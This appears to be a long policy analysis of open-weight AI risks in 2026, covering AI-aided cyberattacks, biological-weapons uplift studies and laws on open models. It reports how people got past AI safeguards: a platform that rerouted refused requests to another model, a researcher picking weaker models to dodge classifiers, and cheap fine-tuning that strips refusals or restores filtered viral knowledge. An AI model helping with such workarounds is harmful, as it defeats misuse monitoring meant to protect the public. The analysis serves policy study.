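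A security consultant told Axios that people on Russian-language forums were already discussing in June how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. That satisfies much of the premise of discovery, since people with bad intentions had heard of the capability, but it isn't evidence of an attack.

So far, no major attack has been publicly linked to an open-weight model, while hosted models have been linked to the discovery of PHP2Shell and to the July break-in. But attackers could be using open-weight models often without investigators finding out, because private users may keep no records and a victim sees only the exploit. The lack of a documented case is therefore weaker evidence that attackers aren't using these models than it would be for a hosted model.

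### The April warnings and Lambert's reply

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the company and several commentators warned about what would happen if criminals got such a model. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects some of these warnings. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that it "would be an actual disaster" if the model fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, expected that attackers would be able to exploit previously unknown flaws in essentially all software, and that chaos would follow.

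In August, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, described GLM-5.3 as another step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong cyber skills. Early in the autumn, more than a month after the weights came out, he argued that the warnings had been wrong, because GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold set by Mythos and little seemed to have changed. He also claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trouble rather than a new kind of risk.

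After the events of Black October, Lambert wrote on 30 October that he largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software, and he gave more credit to those in AI safety who had described it as a period of instability. In defence of his claim, he wrote that the trouble had so far fallen on companies that run large digital products, and that public infrastructure was still working. A newspaper report that the specialists who respond to cyber attacks were overstretched looked to him like "the system working". He also stressed how much an attacker needs besides an exploit. For example, someone using Epoch's Firefox attack would still have to get people to visit the page.

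Lambert is right that a working exploit is far from a disaster, but his conclusion about April doesn't follow from what happened after August. Defenders had almost five months with Mythos in between, and through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme, they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The quiet September after GLM-5.3's release might mean that a Mythos leak would have been harmless, or that this head start worked, as anyone who thinks the warnings were justified would expect.

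The events of October don't vindicate the people who issued the warnings either. Defenders and researchers found the PHP flaws with the help of hosted models, and the worst confirmed attack took over 24 firewalls. If Wiblin's "disaster" means hospitals, payments or power failing across a country, nothing like it has happened. "Severe" and "chaos" are harder to check, because neither Anthropic nor Mowshowitz said how much damage would qualify.

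The two positions would be easier to compare if they included figures. The warnings would be weakened if models at GLM-5.3's level stayed public for a year or two and losses from cyber attacks kept to their earlier trend. Lambert's position would be weakened if attackers with modest skills used an open-weight model to disable essential services for days, or if losses rose several times over and more capable hosted models didn't explain the rise. A steady increase in costly but repairable incidents would roughly match his prediction, and would support the premise about governance but not the one about catastrophe.

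### Can repairs outrun the lag?

The argument from irreversibility is weaker for software than for most other dangers. Nobody can recall GLM-5.3, but people can fix the software it attacks, whereas they can't fix the human body to withstand biological weapons. Defenders with early access to a hosted model can find flaws in that software, publish fixes and get users to install them. If they finish before an open-weight model becomes as capable, criminals who download that model won't be able to exploit those flaws. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* describes the central risk as a matter of who gets the capability first. Mozilla got it first and used Mythos to produce about 14 months' worth of fixes in 30 days.

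The head start helps more when people install the fixes quickly. Suppose defenders publish fixes two months after a hosted model gains a new skill, and half of the unrepaired machines then update every *h* months. If an open-weight model reaches the same skill *L* months after the hosted model, the share of machines still exposed at that point is 2^(−(*L* − 2)/*h*). AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months. The update speeds below are invented.

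| Kind of system | Half of the remaining machines update every | Exposed after a four-month lag | Exposed after a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast updater, such as Firefox | Week | 0.2 percent | Almost none |
| Slow enterprise system | Three months | 63 percent | 31 percent |
| Device that nobody updates | Never | 100 percent | 100 percent |

Almost all of the fast updater's users are patched in time at either end of the range, although the remaining 0.2 percent of Firefox's 200 million users is still about 400,000 people. For the slow enterprise, three more months of lag halve the share of machines exposed, but nearly a third are still vulnerable. A longer lag does not protect the neglected device.

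In the case of PHP2Shell, the number of exposed machines that Wiz could see fell by about 67 percent in the first week, equivalent to halving every four or five days. Server owners can evidently act quickly when a flaw is in the news. But nearly half of the organisations originally affected still had a vulnerable machine at the end of that week, and an attacker may need only one. The decline also tends to slow, because the remaining machines are the ones nobody maintains.

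Some organisations couldn't have updated promptly even if they had wanted to. According to GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026), a day after the fix came out Red Hat had still not released it for one of the PHP versions it supplied to businesses, and versions before 8.2 got only source-code patches instead of an official release. Volunteers did much of the work. PHP also runs in products that their owners don't think of as using it, such as the firewalls. By 28 October the Dutch cyber security centre was tracking 757 products, of which it listed 218 as vulnerable, 144 as fixed and 354 as under investigation.

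Plex had fixed its flaws in early August, more than two months before the attacks, but home users hadn't installed the new version. Alpine Linux's members are experienced, but they first upgraded GitLab to the wrong version, and the way they had packaged the software kept their next upgrade from fixing the flaw.

The calculation also assumes that defenders find the flaws that attackers will find, but missing even a small share can leave attackers a way in. If defenders have repaired 90 percent of the flaws a model can find, and an attacker finds ten at random, the chance that all ten have been repaired is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. But when an attack needs several flaws at once, defenders can stop it by repairing any one of them. Mozilla stopped one such attack by repairing the unpublished flaw in Firefox.

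Publishing a fix also gives attackers new information. The months of lag protect people from flaws that defenders found and users patched before August. They don't help with a flaw that Mozilla fixes today, because GLM-5.3 is already public and can turn the fix into an attack in a day or two. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates weekly. If fixes become public at random times during the week and go out with the next release, users wait three and a half days on average, and five fixes in seven are public for more than two days before any user receives them. Some fixes wait longer in test versions. So even people who update promptly can be attacked before they receive a fix, and defenders give attackers more hints as they repair more flaws.

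Ament and colleagues conclude that developers should keep security fixes private until they can ship them, move them out of test versions sooner, and avoid publishing several at once if an attacker could combine them. These measures would be far less burdensome than stopping the release of open models, and they would also protect against people who misuse hosted models. Open-source projects will find the measures hardest to adopt because they work in public. Secrecy may not protect closed software for long either, given what Mythos did with the Windows fixes.

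### The same model in defenders' hands

Hugging Face turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 after the July attack, when hosted models' safeguards blocked its investigation. An investigator has to read malicious code and reconstruct what it did, and a filter has trouble telling this from planning an attack. A downloaded model also lets a company avoid sharing the records of a break-in, which may contain passwords and customer data.

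Zhipu presented GLM-5.3 as a benefit to defenders from the start. It offered to scan open-source projects' code for flaws and claimed its GLM models had already found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity, including some in the Linux kernel. These are the company's own figures, and Glasswing's members may have found some of the same flaws. Lambert, too, says he saw open models more as a source of balance than the word "fine" had suggested.

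Developers of hosted models have responded by giving trusted defenders access with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does through Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. This would have solved Hugging Face's problem if it had been enrolled with the right permissions beforehand. It is less useful to small firms and volunteer projects that weren't invited, which are often the slowest to fix flaws. For them, an open-weight model may be the only capable one available when they need it.

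But these organisations gain least from being told about more flaws. In October, two companies had already found the bugs in PHP. Its volunteer maintainers still needed time, help with older versions, and users who would install the fixes. An attacker with GLM-5.3 can use an exploit as soon as it works, whereas a defender who finds the same flaw must then fix it and get users to update. Open models help defenders most when the same people can find a flaw, fix it and update every machine, as a large technology company can, or when they are investigating an attack that has already happened.

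## Biological weapons: whether access raises catastrophic risk

The worst confirmed cyberattack of October 2026 took control of 24 firewalls. An attack with a contagious disease could kill people on several continents, but there is much less evidence about whether AI models make such an attack more likely. Some evidence came in September 2026, when Anthropic described five cases of people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

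Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it knew of no other private company that had published such evidence. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm.

### Five cases on a hosted model

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers, which automatically check requests, blocked a request for help writing a grant application for gain-of-function research on a mosquito-borne virus. Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties. It can help people design vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated because the application suggested civilian research, but a military institute was going to carry it out.

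Anthropic found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The platform hid their location by passing requests through American servers, and its developer had added a way to send requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the authorities and the other AI companies affected, but the operator was back within days.

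In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on bird flu. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the models gave limited help, mostly clerical.

The classifiers blocked less in the other three cases. In about an hour, Opus 5, a much stronger model, drafted a complete grant application on the group of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus. Two other researchers worked on toxins, and the classifiers mostly did not interfere because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons.

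Anthropic's report says that tests of AI models "provide evidence of capability". CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* applied that quote to the report's cases of scientists using Claude. Those cases show that scientists in state-supported programmes want to use Claude, but Anthropic says they are not evidence that a biological threat aided by Claude is imminent. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

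If the scientists in the first case had used a downloaded model, no company would have seen the request that started the investigation. Nobody could have traced the request to the platform, banned the accounts or warned other companies. The bird flu researcher could have used the strongest model available for download, with its refusals removed.

Anthropic's controls had limits too. The platform's users could switch to more permissive models, and some still reached Claude through services that didn't record their queries. Anthropic doesn't say whether those other models were open-weight. In a separate case involving electronic warfare software, a researcher used Claude alongside a model running on an internal network, where presumably no company could monitor it.

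Anthropic sells access to a hosted model, so it has a commercial interest in reporting that monitoring is valuable, and outsiders can't check the cases. But if its account is right, monitoring did more to reveal these programmes than to stop them.

Open-weight models can also acquire a hosted model's abilities through distillation, or training on its answers. Anthropic says its research found that distilled models can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over. This counts against The Decoder's suggestion that filters on hosted models also limit the models distilled from them.

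### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Anthropic's cases show what people asked for, but not how much a model helps someone with laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions.

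The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Both groups worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from. The models were hosted, but their safety classifiers were off, so the trial gives a rough idea of what an open-weight model of the same ability could offer.

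The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group. The researchers had expected a much larger effect when they planned the trial, and so had the people asked to forecast its results. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts.

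| Share completing the core tasks, percent | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8 | 40.4 |
| Forecast in the survey | 12.0 | 27.0 |
| Observed | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

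The AI group did better on some smaller measures. In the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. This difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might make success about a quarter less likely or more than two and a half times as likely. The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5 percent. These numbers best fit a modest benefit, but the researchers chose this analysis only after seeing the results, when the main measure had proved uninformative.

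The trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had an equipped laboratory and materials, and they did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project or hide their work. Someone who failed under those conditions would be unlikely to succeed alone in a garage.

The trial may understate the danger in other ways. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model. The trial lasted eight weeks, whereas someone with a downloaded model can keep trying for years. It also studied only novices, but all five of Anthropic's cases involved working scientists, who can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next.

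### Good answers and failed experiments

The models' performance in the laboratory was surprising because they had done so well on written tests. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

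In that study, models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that people don't make full use of the models even in tasks without laboratory work. Laboratory work also requires manual skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) had concluded that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The trial doesn't refute this, since it didn't test motivated attackers, but it does show that most novices can remain unable to do the work even with guidance that looks good on paper. Steph Guerra, the lead author of a later RAND report, was more cautious in August 2026, saying in Axios'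 *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed", although AI's biological abilities were advancing very fast.

The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policymakers, says fine-tuning on specialist material can make an open-weight model "dramatically more capable" in dangerous areas. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss don't support such a strong claim, because most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a web browser.

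Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Their trial ended in August 2025, and its results were published six months later. Nobody has established that open-weight models lag as far behind in biology as AISI found in cyber security, but if they do, people may have been able to download models as capable as those in the trial by the time the results came out. No laboratory trial of models released in 2026 appears to have been published.

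### Evo 2 and the viruses left out

Besides language models, biologists use biological design models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, calls them a different kind of threat from language models. A language model might explain a procedure to a novice, whereas a design model might help an expert create something new.

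Evo 2 is a leading example, and its developers published it openly. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that they trained it on 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of the DNA code. It learns by predicting the next letter, much as a language model predicts the next piece of text. Researchers can use it to estimate the effect of a genetic change or to write new sequences.

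Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, this made the model worse at predicting the properties of human viruses. The developers kept viruses that infect bacteria, which may be useful in medicine. ScienceBlog reports that a team fine-tuned Evo 2 on thousands of these bacterial viruses and had it design 285 new ones, of which 16 worked.

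Researchers could learn that figure only by building and testing the designs, so a design model's abilities are harder to establish than a language model's skill at mathematics. Testers can't responsibly build dangerous viruses to see whether a model designs them well, so they have to rely on computer tests, such as whether the model correctly ranks the effects of known mutations.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, used such tests to check whether fine-tuning could restore what Evo 2's developers had left out. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of mutations, Evo 2's average score for human viruses rose from 0.034 to 0.164. The fine-tuning took about 29 chip-hours, or less than $90 at the price of $3 an hour used earlier. The new score was still low, though close to that of a protein model whose developers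 had not removed viruses. Fine-tuning on some viruses also improved Evo 2's results on their close relatives, but much less on more distant ones.

Wei and colleagues had no version of Evo 2 trained on the excluded viruses, so they couldn't tell how much of the loss they had repaired. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) solved this by training matched protein models from scratch, some with viral proteins and some without.

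Leaving viral proteins out of the training data hurt performance on viruses more in larger models. As models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, those trained without viral data improved only 36 percent as much as those trained with it at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99 percent as much for other proteins. Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, though, and the filtering made almost no difference for some others.

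Fine-tuning then restored nearly all of the lost performance. The cost rose with model size, to at most about $80. The filtered language models of O'Brien and colleagues had resisted an attack that cost about the same. One likely reason for the difference is that the missing protein sequences are available in public databases, while good written material on dangerous biology is harder to collect.

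These experiments weaken the case for relying on filtering to make a biological design model safe to publish, but they don't show that the restored models could design a weapon. A model can rank known mutations better than before and still be of little use for creating a working virus. Progress Educational Trust reports that the Evo 2 team also found laboratory testing of designs to be a major obstacle, because making large pieces of DNA and putting them into living cells is slow and expensive.

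### How many high-risk tools are open

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation, reviewed 57 of the most advanced biological AI tools for an index published in 2025. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* says they rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning each needs a closer look. Several of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a virus escape the immune system. Eight of the 13 were fully open source.

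The ratings are judgements about what the tools could do, and nobody has shown that any of the 13 has helped to make a weapon. The reviewers chose the most advanced tools, so the share rated Red is weak evidence about biological AI in general. Predicting how a virus might escape immunity also helps researchers design vaccines that keep working. Still, these figures suggest that restricting open-weight language models would leave much of the problem unsolved. Guerra told Axios that open tools and data, including those from universities, concern her more than drug companies' proprietary ones.

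Design tools are currently of little use to someone who doesn't understand biology. AI agents could change that by choosing the tools, running them and interpreting the results. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, examines this combination, which the novice trial didn't test. If both the agent and the design tool are open, no provider will see the work.

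### Would small attacks come first?

Even people who accept that AI will eventually make biological attacks much deadlier disagree about whether to restrict open weights now. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues for waiting. He is neutral about open weights and expects them to prove unsustainable in the long run, but thinks a campaign to ban them in advance would use up political goodwill and fail.

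Alexander reasons that governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly once one has happened, so demanding action in advance makes sense only if the first warning would come too late. He thinks it would for an AI takeover, because a clever system would hide its intentions until it was ready to act, but not for human misuse. On Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups, the median number of deaths is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so an attack that would have killed one person will kill two. He expects the government to panic at that point and "ban everything".

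The strongest objection, he says, is that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. The first AI-aided attack could then be enormous.

The two sides disagree about how long that interval is and how often people attempt attacks. Going from 2 times to 1,000 times as effective takes about nine doublings. If AI-aided attempts happen at random at a steady average rate of *r* per year and the interval lasts *T* years, the chance of at least one attempt in that time is 1 − e^(−*rT*). The rates below are invented.

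| Effectiveness doubles every | Length of the interval | Chance of an attempt, if one a year is typical | If one a decade is typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 9 months | 53 percent | 7 percent |
| Four months | 3 years | 95 percent | 26 percent |
| Year | 9 years | Over 99 percent | 59 percent |

Alexander replies that AI would also make attempts more frequent, which would move us from the last column towards the one before it. He adds that hacking alone will probably alarm people enough to act. The first reply is plausible, but no data exist to test it. The second is weaker after October 2026. A month of serious incidents led security teams to repair software faster but, as far as the accounts show, did not lead to a ban on open models.

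People would also have to recognise a small biological attack as a warning about AI models. They might assume the attacker had learned the methods from ordinary reading. Investigators still can't say which model, if any, the October attackers used.

Alexander's argument also assumes that harm grows smoothly as attacks improve. That is reasonable for a poison or a disease that doesn't pass between people, because a better attack reaches somewhat more victims. But an outbreak of a contagious disease dies out unless each patient infects more than one other person on average, so a small improvement could turn a harmless failure into an epidemic. A median of zero deaths is little reassurance, since the median would still be zero if one attack in fifty killed a million people.

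A ban after the first small attack would stop developers from publishing new models, but people would keep the old ones, and later ways of drawing out their capabilities could make them more dangerous. Alexander's plan to wait for such an attack is therefore safe only if the models already public by then can't be developed into something catastrophic. The tests of gpt-oss give some evidence that this was true in 2025 for one model and one well-funded attacker.

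### Why a release stays dangerous for longer

Many of the programs that GLM-5.3 can break today will be gone in ten years, but human bodies change far more slowly. If a biological model has a dangerous ability that nobody notices for ten years, that ability may be just as harmful then, and the person who finds it will have better tools for using it.

Defenders also gain less from a head start than they do in cyber security. After learning that somebody could make a certain virus, they still have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time, and there may be no good reason to vaccinate a population against something that doesn't exist. Publishing the discovery so that others can prepare may also help an attacker. In cyber security, open-weight models trail hosted ones by four to seven months. Even if the lag in biology is the same, that would not be long enough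 to finish much of this work.

But a biological attacker still needs materials, equipment and a place to work. Governments can tighten controls on these after a model's release, and the controls apply whichever model the attacker uses. NTIA's sample scheme for weapons accordingly lets officials restrict either models or materials. Guerra similarly recommends several layers of protection that reinforce one another. Open models may strengthen some of those layers by speeding up work on vaccines and drugs.

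Such controls should work best against people without access to a laboratory, who gained little from AI in the novice trial. They do least against state programmes, which have their own laboratories and experts. Some of these programmes already use hosted models through resellers. The greatest uncertainty is about people between these groups, who have scientific training and access to a laboratory but no team of specialists. A capable model with no safeguards might do some of the work of the specialists they lack. The novice trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so it can't show how much a model would help them.

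## Rules for open models: the laws in force and the proposals of 2026

Controls on laboratories and materials still work after someone has downloaded a model. Most laws about the models themselves have to work before the models are released, because regulators can't enforce them on copies they can't find. Legislators therefore have to decide which models to cover before anyone knows what those models can do. In Europe and California, they based that decision on training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts.

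### Training compute as a trigger

As Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents.

The EU AI Act exempts developers of free, open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption ends once a model poses a systemic risk. This is sensible, since nobody can tell what a model is able to do by reading its published weights.

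For the models it covers, the Act addresses the premise that their capabilities are unknown. According to Özcan and colleagues, the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor misuse of an open-weight model, so it recommends that they focus on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that use the model.

The threshold misses some capable models. By the estimate given earlier, the first stage of GLM-5's training took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, so post-training would have had to add almost half that amount to reach 10²⁵. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. But Zhipu posted the weights of GLM-5.2 three days after launching it, so a designation would probably have come too late to affect the release.

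Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, anyone who modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model, with duties of their own, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b for 2.1 million chip-hours. Someone modifying it would become a provider after using a third of that, or 700,000 chip-hours, which would cost $2.1 million at $3 an hour. A person who spent $1 million retraining the model to be dangerous would get about 333,000 chip-hours, less than half the threshold. Yet when OpenAI retrained its private copies to be dangerous, they went from refusing every long question about biological threats to outscoring OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. The smallest useful changes use far less compute than the threshold. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 18 trillion tokens, and the 26 minutes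 of fine-tuning that made it good at competition mathematics used roughly 1/46,000 of the threshold for that model.

The Commission had reason to set the threshold so high, since a low one would have turned many hobbyists on Hugging Face into regulated providers, and someone planning an attack wouldn't register anyway. A lower threshold could usefully reach only well-meaning companies, such as METR's hypothetical biology start-up that retrains a model heavily and publishes the result. A test based on the subject of the retraining would fit that case better than one based on the compute used.

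### California's two bills

California's legislature tried to hold original developers responsible for derivatives of their models. SB 1047, passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before release, a developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparably grave harm. Responsibility shifted to whoever fine-tuned the model only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. The original developer would therefore have remained responsible for the derivative made by the $1 million attacker in the example above, if the original model had been large enough for the bill to cover.

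This bill came closer than the European rules to addressing the actual difficulty with open weights. It also exposed developers to liability for changes they could neither see nor prevent, which critics expected to deter open releases. The bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies of a model under their own control, so it did not solve the problem that an open release can't be undone.

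Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The biological design models and GLM-5 are evidence for his objection.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires much less. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and large developers above it must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, release a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't forbid any release or hold a developer responsible for what outsiders do to its model. Incident reports are also less useful for models with open weights, because a developer may never hear about an incident on someone else's machine.

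ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, as of 20 October 2026, no published Chinese model was thought to have used 10²⁶ operations in training. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵. If that estimate is right, California's 10²⁶ threshold does not cover GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, the open-weight models that most worried government testers.

Lowering the threshold would bring in more models each year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that by the end of 2028 between 103 and 306 models would have been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10²⁶. They also forecast that a moving threshold, covering any model trained with at least a tenth as many operations as the largest run so far, would add only 14 to 16 models a year, which a testing institute could plausibly handle. But that threshold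 would rise as the largest run grew. If the largest run went from 5 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁷ operations, a new model trained with 10²⁶ would fall outside the rule, although it would be no less dangerous than one covered the year before.

### The letter of July 2026

Kimi K3 turned open weights into a political dispute in Washington. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the model's debut prompted American companies to organise to defend open models, while the Trump administration considered measures including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distillation.

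The open letter of 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), first appeared with 25 signatories. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 250, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI. CrowdStrike and Cohere also signed, although both have published worrying findings about Chinese open models.

Much of the letter repeats the economic case for open weights, including cheaper access for start-ups and less dependence on one supplier. On safety, the signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They therefore fully accept the premise that release is irreversible.

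The letter's signatories deny that this justifies prohibition. They argue that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers, and that outsiders can find and repair flaws that a single company would miss. They add that hosted models fail too, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They could have cited OpenAI's agents, which had broken into Hugging Face earlier that month, as an example of such a failure. The letter asks for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

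That last request is the weakest part of the letter. It suits phishing better than biological weapons, for which proof of harm might come only after an attack. The signatories also have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run downloaded models, and several of the others rent out computers for the same purpose. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it helps to explain why a letter about AI leadership contains so little about biology.

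### Anthropic's separate position

Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei explained why in a statement published by Anthropic. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter about competition, customers' control and targeted legal measures against improper distillation.

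Amodei's main worry is that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military domination or repression. That danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights, and he thinks the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to an army. His second worry is misuse, and he considers open weights riskier in this respect because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But he points out that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models wouldn't help, since the people who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

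He proposes keeping advanced chips from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or hosted. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt from the tests.

The two sides disagree most about whether wide access favours defenders. The letter's argument draws on computer security, where defenders can use the same model as attackers to find and fix flaws. Amodei's counterexample is biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, while the defence would take years even if it went well. Each argument is stronger in the field it draws on, which fits the evidence in the earlier sections, though no trial has yet shown a model giving anyone the ability to make such a virus.

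He wants testing before release to settle such questions, but it can settle them only in part. A test can show that a model finds mistakes in laboratory instructions. Whether attackers or defenders gain more also depends on vaccine factories and on how quickly people install updates, which no test of a model measures.

Mandatory testing also needs a pass mark, and Amodei doesn't propose one. One possible rule is that a model must not give serious help with biological weapons even after fine-tuning. No known safeguard reliably survives fine-tuning by a determined attacker, so a model that had learned the dangerous material would fail, however well it refused requests beforehand. The rule would in effect ban publishing the most capable models unless their developers had kept that knowledge out of them. That may be the right result in biology, but people who support "testing, not bans" may be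 supporting such a ban without realizing it. Amodei hopes that newer training methods will make safer open models possible.

Anthropic sells a hosted model, and testing requirements and action against distillation could burden its competitors. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that domestic rules penalising open models would favour closed ones in the United States and give other countries the lead in open models. Amodei accepts that testing must be global to work, which means persuading the Chinese government. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it is also in China's interest.

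### Export controls after publication

An export control requires an exporter to get permission for a transfer. It works only if the government can enforce that requirement against the exporter and refuse the recipient. After a developer posts a model's weights, a person in another country can download them from a stranger, and neither has any reason to apply for a licence.

American law has largely accepted this. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted open-weight models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, it also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if its training exceeded that threshold. *The open weight paradox* calls the rule largely symbolic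 because of its exemptions.

The second exemption follows from the first, since there is little point in controlling a closed model that is weaker than one anyone can download. Each open release would therefore have raised the level below which closed models were exempt. This wrote the moving baseline from the 2024 review into law. The government rescinded the rule in May 2025.

The Commerce Department has treated hosted models differently. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic in an unpublished letter that the company needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever that person was. According to Khawam, Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that a second letter on 26 June made exceptions for certain trusted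 partners, and that Fable came back on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions.

Lawyers still disagree about whether the government had the power to do this. One question, raised in an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, is whether a company that answers a foreigner's prompt has "exported" anything. In practice, though, one letter cut off most of the world from two models. A letter could not have done the same to GLM-5.2, which Zhipu published four days later.

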